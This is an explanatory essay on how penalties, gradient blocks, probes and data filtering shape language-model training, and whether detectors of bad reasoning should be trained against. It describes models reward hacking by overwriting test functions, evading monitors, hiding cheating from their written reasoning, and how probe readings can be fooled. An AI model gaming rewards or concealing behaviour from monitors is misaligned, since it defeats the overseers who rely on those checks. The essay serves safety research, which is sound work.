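# When Training Interventions Create Optimisation Pressure Against Themselves

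## How training changes a model, and where an intervention can act

A training intervention is anything a developer adds to a machine-learning model's training, beyond the task itself, to prevent or shape what the model learns. Developers can penalise unwanted behaviour, block part of the learning signal, edit the model's internal state or filter the training data. Some interventions stop the unwanted behaviour, but under others, training changes the model so that the behaviour continues in a way the intervention does not affect. Researchers disagree about why some interventions work and others do not.

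*Steering RL Training*, a study from December 2025, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model with about four billion parameters, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The model earned a reward when its code passed a set of tests, but an answer could replace the function that ran the tests, so that wrong code passed. The researchers think a careless developer could easily leave this loophole open. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps, and after training it cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning high reward without doing what the developer meant the task to require.

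The obvious remedy is to run a detector over the model's answers and lower the reward whenever it flags cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong penalties cut the cheating share of a coding agent's passing solutions from 82–91% to 1–5%. But when *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) returned to the Qwen3-4B loophole with ten runs per condition, most runs with a straightforward penalty still ended in reward hacking. Such a penalty applies only to detected cheating, which can fall because the model cheats less or because it cheats in ways the detector misses. The second outcome is evasion, a change that lowers an intervention's signal while the unwanted behaviour remains.

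### What one training step does

A language model is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights. The model converts text into numbers, runs them through a series of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers that each layer passes to the next are called activations. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same for every input until training changes them.

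The loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing on a batch of training data. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. The optimiser, usually a form of gradient descent, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on the next batch.

This procedure does not distinguish between ways of reducing the loss. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking and several related failures to this. A model that solves its coding problem and a model that reads the unit tests can earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. The paper describes evasion of a constraint as the gradient moving in directions that still reduce the loss, rather than as concealment.

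*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts the two kinds of training relevant here by what each one updates. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and the optimiser raises the probability of each next token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own whole answers, a scorer rates them, and the optimiser makes better-rated answers more likely and worse-rated ones less likely. The scorer can be an ordinary program that runs tests, because the optimiser needs only the score and no gradient through the program.

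The coding study used this second kind, with sixteen answers to each problem and 256 answers per step, and its algorithm compared each answer's score with the others in its group. At a starting rate of 0.09%, an answer that cheats or tries to will appear about once every four or five steps, which was often enough for training to reinforce cheating. In the version that Wong and colleagues ran, code received 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, so a successful cheat scored 3.5. Honest attempts succeeded roughly 35% of the time when cheating took off, so they averaged about 1.55. A successful cheat therefore scored well above its group's average, and the optimiser made answers like it more likely.

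Adding a penalty of 3.0 and a detector that is right 90% of the time, with random errors, lowers the average reward for cheating to 0.8, because nine cheats in ten keep only the 0.5 for compiling and one in ten keeps the full 3.5. Wong and colleagues put the average for an honest attempt at about 1.25 after penalties for false alarms, so training now favours honest work. This calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random. If its misses follow a pattern, cheats that fit the pattern keep the full reward, and training reinforces each one the model samples. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, simulated detectors with random errors suppressed reward hacking and preserved coding performance as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher measured accuracy.

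A single update also teaches a model more than the developer intends. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire, a company that sells tools for shaping training, breaks one gradient into labelled components. The training text was simple mathematics written in pirate-speak. The update strengthened the model's mathematics and pirate-speak, but also its use of encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So". A developer who wants the model to learn the mathematics without the pirate-speak has to go beyond ordinary training.

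Doing so usually takes a detector, meaning any tool that flags unwanted behaviour. It may be a programmed check, a second language model that reads the answer, or a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and scores them for a concept such as deception. The simplest kind takes the activations z, multiplies them by a fixed list of numbers v and adds a constant:

score = v · z + b

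The list v defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along it the model's current state lies. Wong and colleagues used a somewhat more elaborate probe and turned its score into a yes or no with a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent validation examples.

Every detector relies on a proxy for the behaviour it is meant to catch. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses a language model to find such cases in the full record of reasoning and actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may miss some. Missed cases only distort the count when a detector is used just for measurement, but if the detector also helps set the reward, training can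 reinforce the cheating it misses.

### The places to intervene

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether they change the data, the prompt, the activations or the reward. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) covers only methods that use the model's internals, and adds the choice of whether to retrain the probe during training. Neither has a separate category for the gradient. Adding one, and counting prompts as data, gives four places where a developer can intervene: the data, the activations, the reward and the gradient.

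A developer can intervene on the **loss or reward** by adding a term to it. In supervised training, the total loss becomes task loss + λ × penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. In reinforcement learning, the reward r becomes r − λs, where s is the detector's score. Nanda distinguishes between backpropagating through a probe into the model's weights and giving the optimiser only the probe's score.

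**Gradient.** The developer keeps the loss the same but changes the update computed from it. The least selective method is to freeze chosen weights. Gradient projection is more selective and removes from each update g the component along a chosen unit vector v, leaving g − (g · v)v. Both methods affect what the model learns next but leave its current behaviour unchanged.

**Activations or weights.** The developer changes the model's calculation while training runs. To remove a direction v (a unit vector) from the activations z, the developer replaces z with z − (z · v)v, and every later layer has to work without that direction. A developer can also add a direction. Bhalla and colleagues describe steering a model *towards* an unwanted trait during training. The steering already supplies the trait, so the data's reward for it changes the weights less, and the developer removes the steering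 afterwards. Weight edits shrink or overwrite the weights that seem to produce the behaviour.

**Data.** The developer removes or down-weights examples that teach the unwanted behaviour. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is screening, which drops flagged answers from the update, neither rewarding nor punishing them. Inoculation prompting also changes the data. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, so the model can learn the behaviour as a response to that request rather than as a general habit, then removes the request at deployment.

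Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to introduce traits such as overconfidence and formality, then compared how well reward changes, steering, filtering and inoculation prompts kept the model from learning them. Every method reduced the traits substantially, although filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits that spread across a whole answer. These traits were mild, and the model could perform its task well without them. A trait that helps to earn the reward is harder to keep out, for reasons that can be seen even in a very small model.

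### A model with two routes

Let the model be f(x) = w₁·x + w₂·(0.3x), and let the task be to output x. The weight w₁ carries the unwanted route, and the developer watches it. The second route can do the same job through w₂, more weakly, and nobody watches it. Take half the squared error as the loss, let x² average 1, and write e for the error in the model's overall multiplier:

e = w₁ + 0.3w₂ − 1

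The gradient is then e for w₁ and 0.3e for w₂. Both are zero whenever w₁ + 0.3w₂ = 1, so infinitely many combinations of the two weights do the task perfectly. The starting weights and the steepness of each route determine which combination training reaches. If both weights start at zero and there is no intervention, training stops at about w₁ = 0.92 and w₂ = 0.28, and the first route supplies 92% of the output.

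**(a) A penalty on the route the model already uses.** The model starts at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, and we add a penalty of ½λw₁². The task error is zero at the start, so the only gradient comes from the penalty, which pushes w₁ down. As w₁ falls, the output falls short of x, and the resulting error pushes w₂ up. With λ = 1, w₁ and the output quickly drop to about half their starting values, and then w₂ slowly makes up the shortfall while w₁ falls towards zero. For any positive λ, training leads to the only resting point, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/0.3, or 3.33. The output is then the same as before the penalty, but it now comes entirely from the unpenalised route.

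An older essay on AI safety, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, describes the same pattern in a system that chooses among options. If designers penalise the system's highest-ranked option, the next best may be the most similar one that the penalty misses. The essay links this to domains with too many alternatives for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because a person can check every other square. But if a machine whose goal is human happiness is banned from giving people heroin, it could still give them many other chemicals.

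The two-route model makes the problem look worse than it need be, because it has no good route for the optimiser to take. If we add a third, honest route, w₃·(0.5x), with no penalty, case (a) ends with about 74% of the output on the honest route and the rest on the unwatched one. Nanda notes more generally that gradient descent tends to take the path of least resistance. An intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task, but if an acceptable alternative exists, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn.

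**(b) A block on the route the model already uses.** If we again start from w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, but freeze w₁ instead of penalising it, the task is already satisfied, so both gradients are zero and there is no update for the freeze to stop. Nothing drives the behaviour into w₂, but the unwanted route still works exactly as before, because blocking a gradient can prevent learning but cannot undo it.

**(c) A block before the model has learned anything.** Training starts from w₁ = w₂ = 0 with w₁ frozen, so the error is −1 and only w₂ can change. Both the gradient of w₂ and its effect on the output carry a factor of 0.3, so the error shrinks at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the rate it would if only w₁ were trained. Given enough time, w₂ still learns the whole function. With a step size of 0.1, training w₁ alone would reduce the error to 1% in 44 steps, while training w₂ alone takes about 510. A developer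 who checked after 50 steps would find 64% of the error remaining and might reasonably conclude that the block had worked.

Goodfire asserts in its essay that this happens in real networks, where projecting a concept's direction out of the gradient will eventually fail if the data requires that concept. The company has a commercial interest in contrasting such methods with its own. But Fel and colleagues, who also work there, derive a similar result in a two-layer linear model. The blocked part receives no gradient and stays frozen, while a new route grows from the first step at a rate proportional to the remaining task error. This growth stops once the model has converged.

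Their block removes a direction from the activations, so unlike the block in case (b), it cuts the old route out of the model's output as well as its updates. Deleting w₁'s contribution to the output in case (b) would have the same effect. The error would change from 0 to −1, and w₂ would then grow as in case (c). An activation edit can therefore restart learning in a model that has finished learning, while freezing a weight would not.

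**(d) No examples of the function.** This intervention removes the training examples whose target is f(x) = x. Without them there is no error to reduce, so there is no gradient on either weight, whether or not one is blocked. A model that starts from zero learns neither route, but one that starts from w₁ = 1 keeps that weight. Filtering data, like blocking gradients, therefore does not remove behaviour the model already has.

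### Created pressure, task pressure and later reversal

These cases differ in where the gradient comes from. One way to find the source is to imagine removing the intervention and see which gradients remain. In case (a) none would remain. The gradient was zero until the penalty was added, so the penalty created the pressure. In case (c) the pull towards f(x) = x existed before the block, which only closed one of the two routes there. This is task pressure, the pull of the remaining task objective towards a trait that an intervention is meant to block. Cases (b) and (d) have neither kind of pressure.

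The two kinds can act together, as in case (a), where the penalty drives the behaviour out of w₁ and the task drives it into w₂. Without the examples that require f(x) = x, the same penalty would shrink w₁ to zero and leave w₂ at zero, removing the behaviour as the developer wanted.

The coding model is under both kinds of pressure. A penalty makes an undetected cheat worth more than a detected one, a difference that exists only because the developer added it. The tests still give a reward of 3.0 for any pass, even one obtained by cheating. Screening removes the penalty but leaves the test reward. *Steering RL Training* tested screening with a perfect detector, so no successful cheat contributed to an update. Cheating still rose to 0.9%, compared with roughly zero with a penalty. The paper attributes this to answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem. Those answers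 did not count as cheats, so they stayed in training with full reward, and the model's habit of replacing the test function kept growing. The gap is small and rests on three runs per condition, but the mechanism is task pressure on a related behaviour and does not involve detector error.

Later reversal differs from both. Suppose a developer trains from zero as in case (d), ends with both weights at zero, and publishes the model. Someone else then adds the missing examples back and trains without any block. The error falls to 1% in about 40 steps, mostly through w₁. This is a real weakness for a developer who releases weights, but it doesn't show that the original intervention created optimisation pressure against itself, because the new gradient comes entirely from the examples that were added back.

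Researchers measure this kind of return with a relearning test, which trains the model briefly to see how quickly supposedly removed knowledge comes back. A fast return alone doesn't show whether the model evaded the intervention or is merely easy to retrain. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking what the model outputs before any further training. At that point, the model from case (a) still outputs x, even though its watched weight is zero, while the model from case (d) outputs nothing until it trains on the examples again.

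## The view that no detector should be used in training

In the two-route model, anyone can see the unwanted function move from w₁ to w₂ by inspecting its two weights. A language model has billions of weights, so its developer relies mainly on detectors to notice such a move. Because training on a detector can reinforce whatever it misses, some researchers conclude that developers should use detectors of bad reasoning or bad intentions only to inspect models, never to train them.

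Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, includes a much-quoted early statement of this view. Yudkowsky writes that optimising against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", meaning thoughts at odds with what the developer wants, partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

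Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers may train a model on its final output, but never on the method that produced the output or on the technique used to analyse that method, because they rely on that technique to find out that the model is misbehaving. The method includes the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The essay responded to a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for suspicious reasoning kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

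### From an imperfect detector to an uninformative one

The argument starts from the claim that every detector is imperfect. Yudkowsky argues that this is because developers can compute a loss only from what they can observe, and they cannot determine from any observation whether an output is aligned. A system can earn a high rating either by doing what the raters want or by deceiving them.

Some bad behaviour will therefore escape the detector. As with the coding model's penalty, training can exploit these misses only if they follow a pattern. Yudkowsky argues that human raters' mistakes do follow a pattern, so a system that learns to predict their ratings also learns their mistakes.

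Training then favours both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the detector misses. If the detector finds nothing after training, the developer learns little about which of the two it has got. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) is a 2026 essay that mostly favours some training on detectors. It still accepts that one would mostly expect a detector used in training to find nothing, even if the model is misaligned.

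How soon this happens affects how we should interpret experiments. Mowshowitz thinks that fooling a monitor is harder for training to discover than not cheating, so he expects a model under a little pressure to avoid getting caught by behaving well, and to start fooling the monitor only under much more pressure. If he is right, a penalty that works early in training may still fail later.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) applies the argument to reinforcement learning, where no gradient passes through the detector. The post argues that even if only one sampled answer in 10,000 were a lie that the probe missed, that would be far too many, because reinforcement learning already finds much rarer behaviour. For example, nobody expects a model without such training to make, in 10,000 tries, the mathematical discoveries that a trained model makes in one. At 256 answers per step,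 the batch size in the Qwen3-4B study, a missed lie would appear about once every 39 steps.

Even when a lie that the detector misses does occur, training won't reinforce it if honest answers to the same problem earn just as much reward. Commenters on the post also object that a reward changes the model's behaviour directly but its internal representations only indirectly. They therefore expect a different kind of evasion, but still think evasion is possible.

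### Testing a model and training it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives a numerical example. A laboratory has a list of training ideas, and one idea in ten produces an aligned model. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the laboratory trained 1,000 models using ideas drawn at random, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. Ninety of the aligned models would pass, and so would 90 of the misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

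The laboratory can get that 50% by training a model, testing it at the end, discarding it if it fails and starting again with another idea. About 18% of models pass, so this takes five to six training runs on average.

Now suppose that the laboratory adds a term to the loss that penalises failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. The penalty then has to change the weights of the 810 misaligned models that fail only slightly. All 1,000 models end up passing and 100 of them are aligned, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott concedes that the 10% figure isn't strictly mathematical, because nobody can be sure what path gradient descent takes once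 the loss changes.

The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably give the money to a French speaker. But if they advertise the sentence and the prize on a poster, the money will go to the first person who looks up the translation.

If the ideas are independent, as MacDermott assumes, the sixth attempt is as good as the first. Nothing carries over from a failed model to the next one, so a pass still means 50%. In real development the ideas aren't independent, most obviously because engineers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get. MacDermott accepts that this can overfit to the test, but points out that in ordinary machine learning it is a much smaller problem than training on the measure directly. The overfitting presumably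 gets worse as the changes between attempts get smaller. A laboratory that slightly adjusts the same model after every failure and then retests it is making by hand the small change that the penalty would have made.

The ideas are also likely to succeed or fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a direct reply to MacDermott, points out that they come from one community whose members talk to each other, so each failure should lower the estimate of how good the remaining ideas are. Suppose there is an even chance that the ideas each work 20% of the time or that none of them works. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. After ten failures, a pass means only about a 19% chance, and after twenty, about 3%. The test is as accurate as before, but a long run of failures suggests that no idea works,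 in which case every pass is false. A laboratory that keeps trying ideas until one passes ends up with an aligned model about 35% of the time, which is better than the 10% average but well below the 50% for a pass on the first attempt.

Mowshowitz is stricter than MacDermott about this kind of use, and counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as pressure against the monitor. The OpenAI researchers had a milder version of this worry, that repairing only the loopholes a monitor finds might slightly favour those it can't find, although they had seen no evidence of this.

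Discarding models that fail the test also requires a reasonably good test and some aligned models. MacDermott calculates that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are merely twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several independent tests would help. In the original example, adding a second test as good as the first would raise that chance from 50% to 90%, but it would take about eleven training runs instead of five or six.

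The reply to MacDermott disputes that testing always beats training. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9, and passing the test multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. Training on the test may reduce that multiplier to 1, but it may also raise the starting odds. If the test became worthless, training would have to make more than half of all models aligned to do better than simply discarding models that fail. According to the reply, this kind of gain is possible if the training happens early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass, and the values it learns then persist. The reply also argues that closeness in weights doesn't determine what the optimiser will do. If the rest of the loss is already ten units higher for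 misaligned models that pass the test, a one-unit penalty for failing changes little.

A laboratory that can afford only one run, and will deploy the model whether or not it passes the test, gets no benefit from discarding failed models and has a 10% chance of an aligned one. Anything that raises those odds helps that laboratory, even if it ruins the test. These are all arguments about what could happen, and the reply includes no measurements of how much training on a test raises the share of aligned models.

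### Why rule out internals and allow behaviour?

Mowshowitz's rule lets developers train on outputs, but judgements of outputs are also imperfect. Nanda made this objection in the 2026 post where he defended research on using internals in training. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants, and that under the current convention developers accept this for behaviour, reject it for written reasoning and mostly ignore internals. He sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on internals, and thinks whether developers should do it depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

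*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces the reply by Bronson Schoen, who thinks the most important thing is to have a held-out detector, one that developers keep out of training so that they can use it to check the result. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the earlier stages that produced it, first the written reasoning and then the internals. After training on the internals, the developer has no earlier stage to check. If the bad behaviour seems to have gone, the obvious possibility is that the internals now hide it. Schoen also expects AI companies to use any technique that helps unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

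Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, which won't necessarily fail together. If training defeats a linear probe, a non-linear probe or a probe for a different concept may still work. He added that to condemn a technique, critics would have to show both evidence of concealment and that the technique had either failed at its job or broken a useful tool. In his view, written reasoning has proved useful and most internal tools have not.

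Schoen's argument is a good reason to keep at least one detector out of training, but it doesn't show that developers must keep out every tool for reading internals. A developer with two sufficiently different probes could train on one and check with the other. The argument for a complete ban is stronger if nobody knows which tools fail together, and at present nobody knows this well.

Some critics avoid Nanda's charge of inconsistency by rejecting behavioural training too. The same essay cites the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who considers reinforcement learning from human feedback uniquely bad because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to see. Wentworth would rather learn enough about a model's internals to write the desired aim into them directly. His position is consistent, but developers would have to give up the methods they use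 now for one that doesn't yet exist.

In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a narrower rule. He agrees that there is no strong principled reason to train on behaviour and not on reasoning. However, he insists that developers keep some held-out test and never train on it or anything remotely similar. He thinks written reasoning is the best candidate for this test, and ideally would have several.

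The argument depends heavily on the condition about similarity. Suppose the laboratory in MacDermott's example trains on its first test until every model passes, but holds back a second test with the same accuracy. If the training has no effect on the second test, a pass on it still means a 50% chance of alignment. If the training has also taught half of the misaligned models to pass the second test, a pass means about a 17% chance. If all of them have learned to pass it, the second test is useless, even though nobody trained on it.

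Nanda gives similar advice about probes. He expects that after training on a frozen probe, a developer can probably check the finished model by fitting a new probe to it. He is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so during training. This in effect trains the model on the later probes as well, and may teach it to represent the concept in a way that no simple probe can read.

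A developer who holds a detector out of training gives up whatever good it could have done there, and the detector still might not work. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that it is probably better not to optimise written reasoning, but warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the reasoning anyway.

### What would count against the view

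Yudkowsky originally claimed only that *part* of the optimisation goes into concealment, which is hard to refute. The claim that training on a detector is doomed, as MacDermott puts it, is easier to test. Researchers need a task where they can measure misbehaviour without the detector, such as coding with a program that checks answers for cheating. They then train on the detector and compare its readings with the true rate. If the view is right, the readings will fall much further than the true rate. If both fall together, and a held-out detector still distinguishes good answers from bad ones, the view is wrong about that setting. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several experiments in which training on detectors produced honest models under some conditions, such as when the detector was accurate enough.

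Defenders of the view reply that such experiments are too short. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* makes this complaint about one of the most encouraging results. *AI 177 Part 2*, a 2026 issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, makes a similar objection to Goodfire's work, which reduced a model's false statements by using probes on a frozen copy of the original model to reward it. Mowshowitz calls the frozen copy an improvement, but thinks the model would learn to fool it under enough pressure, and that the experiment probably applied too little pressure to cause a serious problem.

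That is a fair objection if evasion takes longer to learn than good behaviour. But unless its defenders say how much training would be enough, no experiment could count against their view. A useful test would train a model with the detector for much longer than the same model takes to learn to cheat without it, and would report the true rate of cheating throughout. If that rate stayed low as researchers made the training longer and the task harder, it would be strong evidence against a general ban. It would be weaker evidence about the systems Yudkowsky has in mind, which would be more capable than the people checking them and could find kinds of evasion those people hadn't thought to measure.

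## The view that it depends on how the signal reaches the weights

Some researchers think that how a detector's signal reaches the weights makes a large difference, whereas supporters of a general ban treat all training on a detector as much the same. Under direct pressure, the optimiser differentiates the detector's score and changes the weights so that the score falls. Under selection pressure, the score only helps decide which sampled answers training reinforces.

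Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both routes on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. In one version, they added a toxicity probe's score to the loss. In the other, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and they used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then trained the model to make the least toxic answer more likely relative to the most toxic one. They suspected that only the loss version let training evade the probe directly. But they used a single random seed, so the mathematics of the two methods is better evidence of how they differ than the results are.

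### The two gradients

If the developer puts the probe in the loss, the total loss is L + λp(h). Here L is the task loss, h is the list of activations that the probe reads, p(h) is the probe's score and λ sets the penalty's strength. Writing θ for the model's weights, the gradient is:

∂L/∂θ + λ · (∂p/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The last factor, ∂h/∂θ, is how much each activation would change if each weight changed slightly. The factor before it, ∂p/∂h, is how much the score would change if each activation changed slightly. For a simple linear probe, ∂p/∂h is just v, the probe's vector of coefficients. The optimiser therefore has exact information about which activations raise the score and which weights control them. It uses this to change the weights in a way that lowers the score, even if the model's answers stay the same.

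In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract the same score from the reward. Let y be an answer, R its task reward and π(y) the probability that the model gives it. The gradient, which the optimiser now follows upwards, is:

E[(R − λp) · ∇log π(y)]

E means the average over the model's sampled answers. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. The bracket in front of it is a single number for each answer that sets how far to move the weights in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the number is negative.

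This formula is a case of a general result in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015). The average of any score f(y) is the sum of π(y)f(y) over all answers. If f doesn't depend on the weights, only π(y) changes when the weights change. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), the gradient of the average is E[f · ∇log π(y)]. The calculation uses the value of f but not its slope, so f can jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, or come from a program or a person.

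Suppose two answers both cheat successfully and earn a task reward of 3.5. With λ = 3 and probe scores of 0.9 and 0.1, their net rewards are 0.8 and 3.2. If the optimiser compares each with their average of 2.0, it makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. It would make the same update if the two scores had been assigned at random. The update contains no information about which activations produced the 0.1, but it still reinforces a cheat that the probe missed.

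The derivation assumed that f doesn't depend on the weights. That is false when the probe reads the model in training, because changing the weights can change the score of the very same text. Schulman and colleagues show that the full gradient then has two terms:

E[(R − λp) · ∇log π(y)] − λ · E[(∂p/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)]

The second term is direct pressure again. Standard policy-gradient training treats each reward as a fixed number, so it leaves this term out. A developer who differentiated through the reward, as some kinds of reinforcement learning do, would bring it back. The result covers policy gradients with a scalar reward (one number per answer), which is the usual method for language models.

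### What a reward cannot teach

A comment on *No, detached linear probes won't save us* gives an example of what the missing term would do. Each layer of a language model reads from and writes to a shared running list of activations. Rotating everything the layers write to this list, and adjusting everything that reads from it to undo the rotation, changes the activations but not the model's outputs. If the list held only two numbers, (1, 0), and the probe's direction were also (1, 0), the probe's score would be 1. A quarter turn would change the activations to (0, 1) and the score to 0, while the model would behave exactly as before.

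Direct pressure can push the weights towards such a rotation, which lowers the penalty without affecting task performance. A policy gradient can't, because the rotation leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. ∇log π(y) therefore has no component in that direction, and multiplying it by any number doesn't give it one.

The rotation example was a reply to the post's author, who had argued in the same thread that the internal representations are as much a part of the policy as anything else. They produce the model's words and are also a consequence of them, because the model reads back what it has written. On this view, training will reinforce an answer that earns more reward and escapes the probe. This is correct but incomplete. Making an answer more likely usually changes the activations too, since the same weights produce both. But at any one step of training, the same prompt and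 answer always give the same activations, so the reward can only favour one answer over another, not one internal encoding of the same answer over another.

The post also compares moving a failing term from the loss to the reward with replacing an optimiser by a worse and slower one. It argues that reinforcement learning can still produce a model that lies undetected. Slower optimisation also weakens the pressure against detected lies, which leaves more time to find undetected ones. The rotation shows that the loss and the reward differ in more than speed, since a policy gradient gets no push at all along that route. The model can still arrive at undetected lying through the text.

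Direct pressure is most dangerous when the probe stays fixed. In the replies to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a commenter proposes constantly refitting the probe and letting the gradient flow through the fitting as well. Rotating the activations would then not evade the probe, because the probe would rotate with them. Nanda's worry about repeated refitting applies here too, because refitting puts pressure on whether the activations can be read at all.

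### How many of the unflagged answers are clean?

People who favour putting probes in the reward also argue that reinforcement learning selects among things the model already does. Suppose the model answers a problem 32 times, and an accurate probe flags 16 of the answers as cheating. The other 16 get a higher reward, so training reinforces them. Because the probe is accurate, most of these went unflagged because they were honest and very few because they fooled the probe, so training moves mainly towards honest answers. A probe in the loss lacks this advantage, because gradient descent can shift one direction in the activations more easily than it can rebuild all the parts of the network that produce cheating.

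Suppose the probe misses 5% of cheats and never flags an honest answer. The 16 flagged answers are then 95% of the cheats, so there are about 16.8 cheats in total. The 16 unflagged answers include 0.8 of a cheat on average, so about 95% of the reinforcement goes to honest answers.

That figure depends on how common honest answers were to begin with. Here is the same probe applied to 1,000 answers:

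| Honest answers | Cheats | Cheats the probe misses | Share of unflagged answers that are cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 900 | 45 | 31% |
| 50 | 950 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 10 | 990 | 49.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 999 | 50 | 98% |

The probe misses about one cheat in twenty, so missed cheats outnumber honest answers once there is fewer than about one honest answer for every twenty cheats. If the probe missed only 1% of cheats, the threshold would be one honest answer for every hundred cheats.

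The table also understates the share of fully rewarded answers that are cheats, because an honest answer earns the full reward only if it succeeds. In the coding experiments described earlier, honest attempts passed the tests about 35% of the time when cheating began to rise sharply. At that rate, if 500 of the 1,000 answers are honest, 175 of them pass, and the 25 cheats the probe misses make up about 13% of the answers with full reward. On problems so hard that only 1% of honest attempts pass, only five honest answers earn the full reward and the share of cheats rises to 83%, even though the probe is no worse and half of the answers are still honest.

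All these figures describe the first few updates. Later updates train on the mix of answers that the earlier ones produced. If missed cheats always succeed and honest attempts sometimes fail, the missed cheats earn more reward on average, and a lead of twenty to one can disappear. The probe's miss rate may also rise, since the developer measured it on the model's original answers.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, shows how this can happen. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a probe to a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. The probe ranked a correct solution above a wrong one about 98% of the time, and the model already solved just over half of the puzzles, so by the sampling argument most of the reinforcement should have been good. When they used the probe's score as the reward, accuracy ended up 25 percentage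 points lower, as the model picked up stylistic features that the probe had associated with correct solutions. The problem appeared only around step 40, as one would expect if the argument holds for the original mixture of answers and later stops holding.

The sampling argument also assumes that misses happen by accident. A model that could work out how to fool the probe, and was inclined to do so, would produce misses at a far higher rate than the one measured.

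### Keeping the reward away from the beliefs

When a probe's output is part of the reward, training still changes the weights that produce the activations the probe reads, although it doesn't aim those changes at the probe. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, uses *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) to describe a system in which the reward wouldn't directly change those weights.

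Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training a language model on interpretability tools in the straightforward way is almost definitely a very bad idea, but he draws an alternative from human compassion. People can feel bad because they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes concludes that the brain's reward responds to particular activations inside a person's model of the world, so the brain already contains a detector whose output feeds into learning.

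On this account, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. Byrnes offers a toy model in which desires are a linear function of beliefs. If b is the list of numbers that represents a thought or plan, and d represents desires, the plan's appeal is d · b, which is positive for a good plan and negative for a bad one. Prediction errors change the system that produces b, while rewards change d. If a detector reads b and reduces the reward for deceptive plans, training changes d so that those plans lose their appeal. The reward doesn't change how the system represents the plans, so it creates no gradient towards a version of b that the detector can't read.

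In a language model, the same weights hold whatever corresponds to beliefs and desires, so a reward changes both. A commenter suggests using the detector-based reward to update only the weights responsible for desires, but adds that such weights may not exist and that it isn't clear how to create them without making the model less capable.

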